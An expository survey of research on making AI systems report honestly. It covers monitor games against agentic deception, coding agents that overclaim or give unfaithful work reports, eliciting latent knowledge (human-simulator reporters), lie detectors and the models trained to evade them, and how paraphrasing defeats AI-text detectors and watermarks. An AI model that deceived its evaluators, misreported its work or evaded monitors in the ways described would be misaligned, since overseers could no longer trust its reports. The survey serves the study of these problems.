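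Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, have a second AI model, the monitor, read the full record of what the agent did. The monitor either describes a deception or reports that there was none, and a verifier checks its claim against the record. The monitor gains c points for correctly exposing a deception, gets 0 for correctly reporting none, and loses c points for any other answer. The agent loses points when the verifier confirms a deception.

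Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent is honest and the monitor accurate in every equilibrium of this game, as long as an honest policy is among the truly best ones and the average penalty for a dishonest policy exceeds the extra overestimation it gains. That gain is 1.5 points for discarding errors in the CUDA example. An imperfect verifier can be enough if its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2 and the penalty still outweighs the gain. A correct claim always earns at least c more than an incorrect one about the same record, so two errors smaller than c/2 can't reverse their order.

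In experiments, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task and by 39.8% at completing online shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But the experiments used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the guarantee assumes that the record shows the deception. If it doesn't, the monitor and the verifier have the same problem as any other evaluator that sees only part of what happened.

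Another way to give evaluators more information is to show them the consequences of an action. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever evaluators are very uncertain, including about what will happen later, and proposes simulating the outcome before asking for feedback. A simulation helps only if it correctly predicts the consequences that distinguish good advice from bad.

Coding agents write much of what the evaluator reads, a possibility that Lang and colleagues left out of their model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking each claim in a report against records of the work, and scoring the report separately from the task. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting import. The paper also warns against rewarding only the absence of false claims,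 since an agent could then do well by leaving things out. An imperfect checker might teach agents to evade it, and nobody has yet tested whether feedback from such checks makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents commonly oversell incomplete work and offers two possible explanations. Evaluators may have rewarded convincing summaries because they couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. In that case, giving evaluators complete records of the agents' work would not have helped, because the training contained no false reports to penalise.

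## Training an AI to report what it knows

An AI system may have information that its evaluator lacks. For example, a coding agent may have run tests whose results a person can't see. The person could ask the agent whether the tests passed, but it is hard to train a system to answer honestly when nobody can check the answer. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where latent knowledge is information that a model has but that may not appear in its outputs.

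Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for a training method that gets an AI to report what it knows, even in the worst case. Here the scorer is the training loss, and it has to separate whole systems, not single outputs. A system that reports what it knows may have the same loss as one that reports what a person would believe.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates the vault's many devices, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a robber take it while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture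 of the diamond.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because of the screen, its internal calculations must represent the screen somehow. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The reporter learns from answers that people supply, which they can do only for cases they understand, and these can include clumsy tampering that anyone would notice. Developers would then hope that a reporter trained on easy cases also answers correctly in hard ones.

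At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. They answer the question about the diamond as follows:

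| What happens | In training? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after undetectable tampering | No | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get perfect scores in the first three cases, so no amount of data of this kind can separate them. If the people labeling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose they mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases because the tampering was slightly too subtle for them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

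A person who sees only the video can't distinguish the last case from the first, because the observations are identical. The predictor's internal calculations differ between the two cases, so the reporter has the information it needs to distinguish them, but training may not select a reporter that uses it.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which the method could fail, specifying how the predictor works, how people reason, and which bad reporter would do at least as well in training as the honest one. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still select the honest reporter. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose another method.

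To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A good sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while saying the event didn't happen. The situation doesn't have to be likely. In most of the counterexamples, the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, although Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be much messier.

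One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to model how people understand the world, whereas a direct translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts. The mapping sounds simpler, so the penalty should favour the direct translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the direct translator's dictionary can keep growing, while the human simulator stays roughly the same size because its size depends on the human model. If the predictor represents only atoms, even working out how many people are in the room requires a long chain of definitions. Suppose the human simulator needs 10 million parameters, while the direct translator needs 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one. The penalty then selects the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one.

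Penalising computation time has a better chance of working, because the direct translator can reuse much of the predictor's computation, while the human simulator has to reason through the human model again. The counterexample requires the reasoning problems in the training data to be fairly easy, so that the human simulator can solve them with little computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would prevent this, and left the idea for further research.

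A second proposal, from a contest in early 2022, is to reward a reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe 197 entries, some of which take this approach. For example, two futures might have the same predicted video, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a robber has taken it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers, so the reward should favour the direct translator.

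The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It estimates the probability a person would assign to each possible situation, then picks one at random with those probabilities. Suppose a person watching an uneventful video would assign a 10% chance to hidden tampering, and 100 of 1,000 such videos really do involve it. The direct translator reports tampering in exactly those 100. The random reporter also reports it about 100 times, but on average only 10 of its reports are correct. Neither a reward for varied answers nor the training questions can separate the two reporters. People are sure of the answers to the training questions, so the random reporter almost always gives the same answers they do.

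Other contestants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers should help much less than true ones. But a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Some entries tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to these too, though it needed an extra pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could hide information in consistent answers. It gave 32 prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published, but it didn't consider any of the proposals a solution.

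Old counterexamples can also be relevant to new methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight quality, giving it the level as an input, and then asking for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. Some contestants had suggested something similar, with numbered evaluators of increasing care. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might learn how the judgments at each level came about. No ideal evaluator produced any of the data, so such a model could behave badly when asked for the ideal level. The objection is a reason to doubt that the method works in general, but not evidence that it fails on current models.

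### What a counterexample leaves open

A successful counterexample shows that a training method has no worst-case guarantee. Like a collision, it doesn't show how often failure occurs, because the situation it describes might be rare or nearly universal among trained systems. Even if a system fits the description exactly, equal losses don't determine which reporter the training will find, and Christiano and colleagues say the answer isn't obvious.

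The counterexamples are also informal. Nobody has built the large predictor or measured the size of its dictionary. Christiano and colleagues compare their arguments to a mathematician's informal proof and say it should always be possible to make them more precise. Until someone does, a counterexample is a plausible argument that a guarantee is missing.

They focus on the worst case because they fear that a method could work on systems with about human ability and fail soon afterwards, without much warning. They also expect this approach to be faster, since they can reject a method on paper without waiting for an experiment. But a method that fails in rare cases may still be worth using, and they say even some of the simplest approaches seem useful in practice.

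### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the system considers most probable. An honest answer can be wrong, as when a football referee relies on a mistaken linesman. But they prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are the same for a system with enough information and a sufficiently accurate model of the world. Rewarding correct answers is therefore a sensible way to try to train honesty.

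They call a system robustly capable on a set of distributions if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. During training, the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that guess is always right.
2. The evaluator makes mistakes on at least one distribution outside training.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that it may produce any of them for all the developers know.

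Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider right. It is a human simulator if the evaluator is a person, but the theorem also covers automated evaluators.

Their example is a system that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training code and never makes a mistake. Y is whether the code is correct, E is the engineer's verdict and D is the system's answer. The goal could be to make D equal Y or to make D equal E. Because E equals Y for all the training code, the same behaviour best achieves both goals.

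The proof uses a system that pursues the second goal everywhere. This system gets the maximum reward in training, so it is robustly capable there, and an indifferent method may produce it. When it is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, it answers "correct" because the engineer would, even if its own best guess is that the code is flawed. More training data wouldn't change this as long as the engineer can judge every example correctly, because all such examples fit both goals.

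A companion theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the system's best prediction of the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator misjudges one program in ten at random, the most likely verdict on each program is still correct, so honest answers remain optimal. But if the evaluator always overlooks a certain memory error, the optimal answer for any program with that error is wrong.

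This second theorem doesn't require the indifference condition, because the honest system earns less reward. But it does require the system to be exactly optimal, which real training rarely achieves. If the overlooked error occurs in one program in a thousand, an honest system loses only 0.1% of the reward, and training may stop before such a small difference affects the system. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that the system's answers affect nothing except the reward.

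### Why indifference matters so much

Under the first two conditions of the main theorem, the two goals agree in training and disagree somewhere else. The third condition assumes that training may produce any system that does well, including the evaluation simulator. Most of the conclusion comes from this assumption. It also doesn't specify how likely each system is, so a method that produced an evaluation simulator once in a billion runs could still count as indifferent.

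The paper's abstract leaves out this condition and claims that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. But even if the reward depends only on behaviour, the learning algorithm may favour one of two systems that behave identically in training. If some algorithm always favoured the honest one, the abstract's claim would be false, but the theorem would still be true.

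Real learning algorithms start from a particular network and change it in small steps, so they reach some functions more easily than others. If simpler functions are easier to reach, this could favour honesty in the code example, because a system that already represents whether code is correct only has to report it, while an evaluation simulator also has to represent what the engineer would miss.

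The large-predictor counterexample shows that a preference for simplicity could favour the human simulator, if that is the simpler reporter. This may be especially likely in language models, because they learn from human writing and already have to predict what people would say. The preference may therefore select either reporter, and predicting which one would require knowing a good deal about the trained network.

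Developers could also examine the network's internal computation. A direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers differently even when the answers agree, so a training method that detected the difference might not reward both equally. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with an internal lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

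The Alignment Research Center raised a related problem with contest entries that tried to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. A reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator that gives the same answers but does not recognisably resemble that model. In the extreme case, the scrambling could be cryptographic. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, a scrambled version can also be simpler than the translator.

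Friedl and colleagues assume, in the developers' favour, that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and colleagues see a mismatch between human concepts and a model's concepts as a central difficulty. Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that dishonesty is possible even without such a mismatch.

### A loss that accepts any feature

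Some researchers have tried to avoid the evaluator altogether by searching a model's activations for knowledge without any human labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced. A language model reads two versions of each question, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". A linear probe then gives each version a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the version is true. Training minimises the sum of this loss over all the questions:

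(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises the probe for giving both versions a probability near one half. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to meet both requirements.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, suppose a probe answers yes if the question has an even number of letters and no otherwise. "Is Paris in France?" has 15 letters, so p_yes is 0 and p_no is 1. The first term of the loss is (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0 and the second is min(0, 1)² = 0, so the probe has the lowest possible loss even though it gives a false answer with complete confidence.

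Their second theorem shows that replacing each of a probe's two probabilities p with 1 − p, on any chosen set of questions, reverses its answers to those questions without changing the loss. This requires a slightly corrected loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Because the loss is the same after the reversal, it can't separate a probe that has found knowledge from one that gives arbitrary answers.

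These theorems don't show that training finds arbitrary features. For example, a linear probe may be unable to count letters from the activations. The feature that training finds depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases, as it does with the reporters, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the method on film reviews using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the method distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. They had trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number of them identified the added word perfectly. Evidently, when several features have the same loss, the starting values can determine which one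 a probe finds.

A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes learned to predict whether Alice thought the review was positive, not whether it was. In another version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to a topic without giving her answer to each question, and almost half the probes learned her opinion on that topic. Such a probe is close to a human simulator, since it predicts what someone believes rather than what is true.

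The experiments show that training can produce a probe that tracks the wrong feature even when the activations also represent the right one. They don't measure how often ordinary text would mislead a probe, because the researchers added these distractions on purpose and, with one model trained to follow instructions, had to repeat an opinion emphatically before the result was as clear.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on a richer kind of consistency. It proposes a predictor that gives probabilities to statements in ordinary language, which take one form for a fact and another for something a person said. Because the predictor uses the same language for observed and unobserved events, developers could ask it about unobserved facts, not just what people would say. The proposal covers only knowledge the model can express in words. Farquhar and colleagues expect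 similar problems in any method that identifies knowledge by its consistency, although their proof doesn't apply to this more elaborate training. A simulated person's beliefs can be consistent too, so consistency alone wouldn't rule out a human simulator.

### Experiments on honesty and lying

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general honesty training carries over to questions that the training doesn't cover. The paper counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The five test settings used versions of Claude models that lied in particular circumstances. In one setting, the researchers had trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell from the reply whether the denial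 is true, although the model's behaviour shows that it can use the instruction.

The techniques could not use labelled examples from the test settings. The best training method taught a model to answer honestly even when a prompt encouraged deception. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Asking the model whether its own statements were true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, or 0.88 for a model with honesty training. More complicated techniques, such as truth probes, did worse than simple prompting and training.

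These results show that honesty can partly generalise without labels for the task, though about a third of the answers were still dishonest. They are weaker evidence that training favours direct translators over human simulators. In at least two of the settings, the questions were multiple-choice or mathematics problems that an informed person could answer, so a model that only predicted what such a person would say would also count as honest.

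*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies language models that withhold or falsify information about censored topics. It has the same limitation, because the researchers checked the models' answers against facts people already knew. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score was 15.3 with ordinary questions, 76.9 when the prompt included examples, and 82.6 with next-token completion, in which the model continues a text. The share of its responses that contained lies fell from 37.6% to 13.1% and 5.6% respectively. The model therefore had much of the information it had been withholding.

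Someone who wants to test a lie detector must also show that the model believes something other than what it says. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

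They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One of them treated every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and chose feminine word endings. But when asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing it, and did so.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. When they prompted ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and all four detectors tended to do better when the model was more capable. On the models trained to lie, the same three detectors scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65, so success on prompted lies was a poor guide to success on trained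 ones.

The fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this success to selection, because they had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. They describe the problem as circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect the lie. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least some setting.

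## Telling AI-written text from human-written text

Teachers and journal editors often want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A detector is a scorer used to predict this from the text alone. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would become less reliable as language models improved. Their argument starts from a limit on every possible detector, even one with unlimited computing power.

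### A ceiling for every detector

Here the true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written ones. Both are probabilities of the same event, so they can't differ by more than TV. No rate can exceed 1 either, so

true positive rate ≤ min(false positive rate + TV, 1).

The AUROC is the area under the curve of these two rates, and the highest curve this inequality allows starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays level. The part of the unit square above it is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Therefore

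AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than chance. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

The best detector doesn't always reach this ceiling, but it can't be far below it. At one threshold, the likelihood ratio's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by TV, and its ROC curve never falls below the straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its AUROC is therefore at least (1 + TV)/2.

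| TV | AUROC of the best detector | Most AI text it can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.945 to 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters to anyone who might accuse a student of cheating. No detector can catch 90% of AI-written texts while flagging only 1% of human ones unless TV is at least 0.89.

### How small TV really is

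The bound doesn't show that detection is hard unless the total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human-written text is small. If TV is 0.95, the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.999, so it rules out almost nothing.

Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better language models have a smaller TV from human text, and supported this with two experiments. In one, they generated artificial three-token sequences from a known random process and trained small neural networks to imitate them. They could calculate TV exactly because they knew both distributions, and it fell as the networks got larger.

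In the other experiment, they compared web pages with texts from four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2. There are too many possible texts to estimate each one's probability, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group's label. The estimated TV between the sequences of labels also fell as the model got larger.

Merging tokens can hide differences between human and model text but cannot create them. If people write "big" where a model writes "large", and both words are in the same group, they get the same label. Apart from sampling error, these estimates are therefore lower bounds on the true TV, but showing that detection is hard requires an upper bound. The experiment is weak evidence that the true TV falls as model size increases, but it provides no evidence that the true TV is small.

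TV also depends on whose writing one compares. The bound applies equally to a comparison between one student's essays and the output of a model trained to imitate that student. If the imitation makes TV small, any detector must either flag much of the student's own writing or miss much of the imitation.

Sadasivan and colleagues had stronger evidence that the detectors of 2023 were easy to evade. They used AI models to paraphrase AI-written passages of about 300 tokens up to five times in a row. One of the detectors looked for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer adds to a model's word choices. At a 1% false positive rate, its detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% after paraphrasing.

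Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of another detector, based on a language model's probabilities, from 0.965 to 0.252. Reversing the detector's scores would have given 0.748, so the paraphrased texts were still distinguishable from human-written ones.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that investigators often have more than one text. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts.

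Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of human posts and 30% of a bot's posts, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two classes is then 0.1, so a detector can learn very little from one post. But in 500 independent posts, a person uses the phrase in about 100 and the bot in about 150. A detector that flags any account with the phrase in at least 125 of those posts is wrong less than 1% of the time for either class.

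A similar guarantee holds for any two distributions with a TV of 0.1. Their overlap is 1 − TV, which is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most the sum of these square roots. This sum is called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and it has two useful properties:

1. It is at most √(1 − TV²). The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the coefficient is at most the square root of the product of these totals. For a TV of 0.1, this is √0.99.
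2. For n independent texts, it is the coefficient for one text raised to the power n.

The overlap between collections of n texts is therefore at most 0.99^(n/2). For 100 texts this is about 0.605, so the TV between the collections is at least 0.39. For 500 texts it is about 0.081, so the TV is at least 0.91. The best detector then has an AUROC of at least 0.69 with 100 texts and 0.95 with 500. With one text, its AUROC is at most 0.595.

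Chakraborty and colleagues' own proof counts how many texts fall in the set where the distributions differ most, as in the example with the phrase. It gives a weaker guarantee, that TV is at least 0.83 for 500 texts, and no useful guarantee for 100. It also assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, which is true only for special pairs of distributions. Correcting this multiplies the number of texts needed by a constant but doesn't change the conclusion.

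Far fewer texts can be enough. If a bot ends 10% of its posts with a sentence that nobody else writes, and otherwise writes exactly as a person does, TV is again 0.1, but 44 posts give a 99% chance of seeing that sentence at least once. Chakraborty and colleagues present their formula, which grows as 1/TV², as the number of texts required, but their proof shows only that this many are sufficient.

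These calculations require independent texts that all come from the same source. Sentences in one essay aren't independent, because they share a subject and an author. If every post is a copy of the first, 500 posts provide no more evidence than one. Sadasivan and colleagues also object that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several essays per assignment. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others belongs to neither class.

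If posts come in groups, such as threads on one topic, and only the groups are independent of each other, counting groups instead of posts is safe. The TV for a whole group is at least the TV for one post in it, so 500 independent groups still give a TV of at least 0.91. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts, but the proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with TV. For groups of ten posts and a TV of 0.1, a dependence of 0.1 on their scale from 0 to 1 is already too strong.

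In one set of experiments, longer passages raised the AUROC of existing detectors from about 0.5 to about 0.9. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed normal distributions, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something besides the extra passage probably contributed.

### How detectors perform in 2025 and 2026

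Commercial detectors now flag very little human writing as AI-generated in academic tests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested one detector, Pangram, on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. Pangram labelled one abstract as AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%).

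*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero both caught every text the researchers generated with three recent models and flagged none of 200 human texts. With so few human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. These texts came from a public benchmark, so the companies may have used them to develop their detectors.

A detector's false positive rate depends on which verdicts count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors can label an essay as AI, human or mixed, and they rarely labeled these essays as AI. But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed labels and lower-confidence verdicts, and Pangram's was also much higher when they included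 mixed labels.

The detectors Pangram and GPTZero don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 it had labelled as human-written. With mixed labels counted as AI, the two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles. In 108 of those, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Their agreement on the other 882 doesn't prove that both were right, since two detectors can make the same mistake.

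Misses are a much bigger problem than false positives, especially when AI rewrites existing text. The study of scientific abstracts also tested Pangram on 400 AI rewrites from each of several language models. The share it missed varied widely by model and reached four in five for Meta's Muse Glimmer, even though only texts it called fully human counted as misses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that high scores on AI-written academic text largely disappeared after software rewrote the text to sound more human.

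Detectors can often reliably identify AI-written text if nobody has altered it, even though language models have improved enormously since 2023. That year, Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that reliable detection would become harder as models became more powerful. Christ, Gunn and Zamir wrote in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that detection without a watermark "becomes hopeless" as AI-written text approaches human text. The warnings about rewriting and paraphrasing have held up much better than these predictions.

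None of this contradicts the AUROC bound. For the unaltered texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, the gap between the true and false positive rates was 1 in the sample. This gap is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV), so the true TV is probably close to 1. The 2023 argument's weak point was its assumption that better models would have a small TV from human text. Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that a model designed to help people write well could produce text that differs from human text because it is better.

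For Muse Glimmer's rewrites, the lower bound on total variation distance is only about 0.2. The distance could still be large, because a detector trained on that model's rewrites might catch many more of them.

### A watermark that only a key can reveal

Nobody knows exactly how far apart human-written and AI-written text are. But Christ and colleagues constructed a hidden watermark for language models, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient scorer can separate a model's watermarked outputs from its ordinary ones.

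Earlier watermarks changed the text in ways that outsiders could detect. In a well-known scheme, the preceding token determines a "green" list of tokens, and the model favours tokens on that list. Sadasivan and colleagues sent a million queries to a model with this watermark and estimated the green lists for 181 common words. They then used the lists to write text by hand that the detector flagged as AI-written.

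Christ and colleagues instead hide the watermark in the random numbers a model uses to choose its words. They treat text as a string of bits, about 17 for each GPT-4 token. For each bit, the model calculates the probability p that the bit is 1. Ordinary sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p, otherwise a 0, so it writes a 1 with probability p. The watermarked model follows the same rule but gets u from a pseudorandom function.

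A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns a number. A truly random function returns an independent random number for each new input, and the same number if an input repeats. A function is pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

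The function's inputs must not repeat. If the input were only the bit's position in the response, the model would use the same numbers every time and give the same answer to a repeated prompt, which anyone could notice. The watermarked model therefore begins each response with truly random numbers, until its choices add up to λ bits of entropy, where λ is a security setting such as 128. A choice that had probability q adds −log2 q bits, so one with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits. From then on, the function's input is this opening and the position of the next bit.

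Because each opening has at least λ bits of surprisal, the model writes any particular one with probability at most 2^−λ. If λ is 128, the probability that at least two of a billion responses share an opening is below 2^−68.

### Proof by reduction

Christ and colleagues prove that an efficient detector without the key could be turned into an attack on the pseudorandom function. Suppose such a detector exists. It may send any prompts it likes, and it says "watermarked" 60% of the time for the watermarked model and 50% of the time for the ordinary one. An attacker can then use it as follows:

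1. The attacker receives a black box that contains either the pseudorandom function with an unknown key or a truly random function.
2. The attacker runs the language model and answers the detector's prompts by the watermarking procedure, taking each pseudorandom u from the box.
3. If the detector says "watermarked", the attacker guesses that the box is pseudorandom. Otherwise, the attacker guesses that it is truly random.

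If the box is pseudorandom, the detector receives exactly what the watermarked model would write and labels it "watermarked" 60% of the time. If the box is truly random, every u is a fresh random number unless an opening repeats. The responses then have almost the same distribution as the ordinary model's, so the detector labels them "watermarked" 50% of the time. The attacker can therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one with an advantage of 10 percentage points. The attack is efficient because the detector and the language model are, so its success contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

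The same steps work for any non-negligible advantage, so no efficient detector without the key can succeed. The reduction doesn't require examining detectors one by one or knowing how they work.

*SoK* (2024), an overview of watermarking, points out that an undetectable watermark preserves quality by every measure a computer can calculate efficiently, since any measure that changed could be used to detect the watermark. A reward model without the key therefore can't separate watermarked replies from ordinary ones, however its developers train it. Ball and colleagues (2025) similarly prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external safety filter can separate certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

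The theorem compares a model's watermarked outputs with its ordinary outputs, not with human writing. A commercial detector might still recognise both as AI-written.

It also doesn't cover a detector with unlimited computing power, which could try every key. Christ and colleagues show that the number of responses such a detector needs grows only in proportion to the length of the key. If the key has 128 bits and almost every response carries the watermark, a few thousand responses are enough. Collecting more texts makes the classes statistically easier to separate, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' argument, but an efficient detector can't benefit because it would have to check the responses against 2^128 keys.

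Similar reasoning answers an objection to the AUROC bound. Language models normally generate their random numbers from a short seed, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of these. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this makes AI-written text so different from human text that TV is almost 1 and the ceiling rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that an efficient detector can't use this difference if the random number generator is sound. For efficient detectors, the ceiling calculated with truly random numbers still holds, with a negligible correction.

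### Detecting the watermark with the key

Someone with the key can calculate u for every bit after the opening. In watermarked text, u tends to be low where the bit is 1 and high where it is 0. The key holder's detector therefore scores each bit as ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the language model, and it finds the end of the opening by trying every position.

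If the text has no watermark, u is unrelated to the bits and the average score per bit is 1. With a watermark, the average is 1 + ln 2 × H, where H is the entropy of the bit. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, H is 1 and the average is about 1.69. For 1,000 such bits, the total is about 1,693 with the watermark and 1,000 without it, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a threshold of 1,300 separates the two with almost no mistakes. The key holder's AUROC is therefore close to 1, while every efficient scorer without the key has an AUROC within a negligible amount of 0.5.

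The key holder can reliably detect the watermark only if the model's bits were uncertain enough. If the model assigned 99% probability to one value of every bit, the entropy per bit, H, is only 0.08. The watermark would add about 56 to the expected total for 1,000 bits, which is less than two standard deviations.

Christ and colleagues guarantee detection when the choices in a response carry at least (4/ln 2) × λ × √L bits of entropy in total, where L is the length of the response in bits. If λ is 128, a response would need about 32,000 tokens to meet this condition even if every bit were completely random. A lower detection threshold would work on shorter texts but would weaken the guarantee against false positives.

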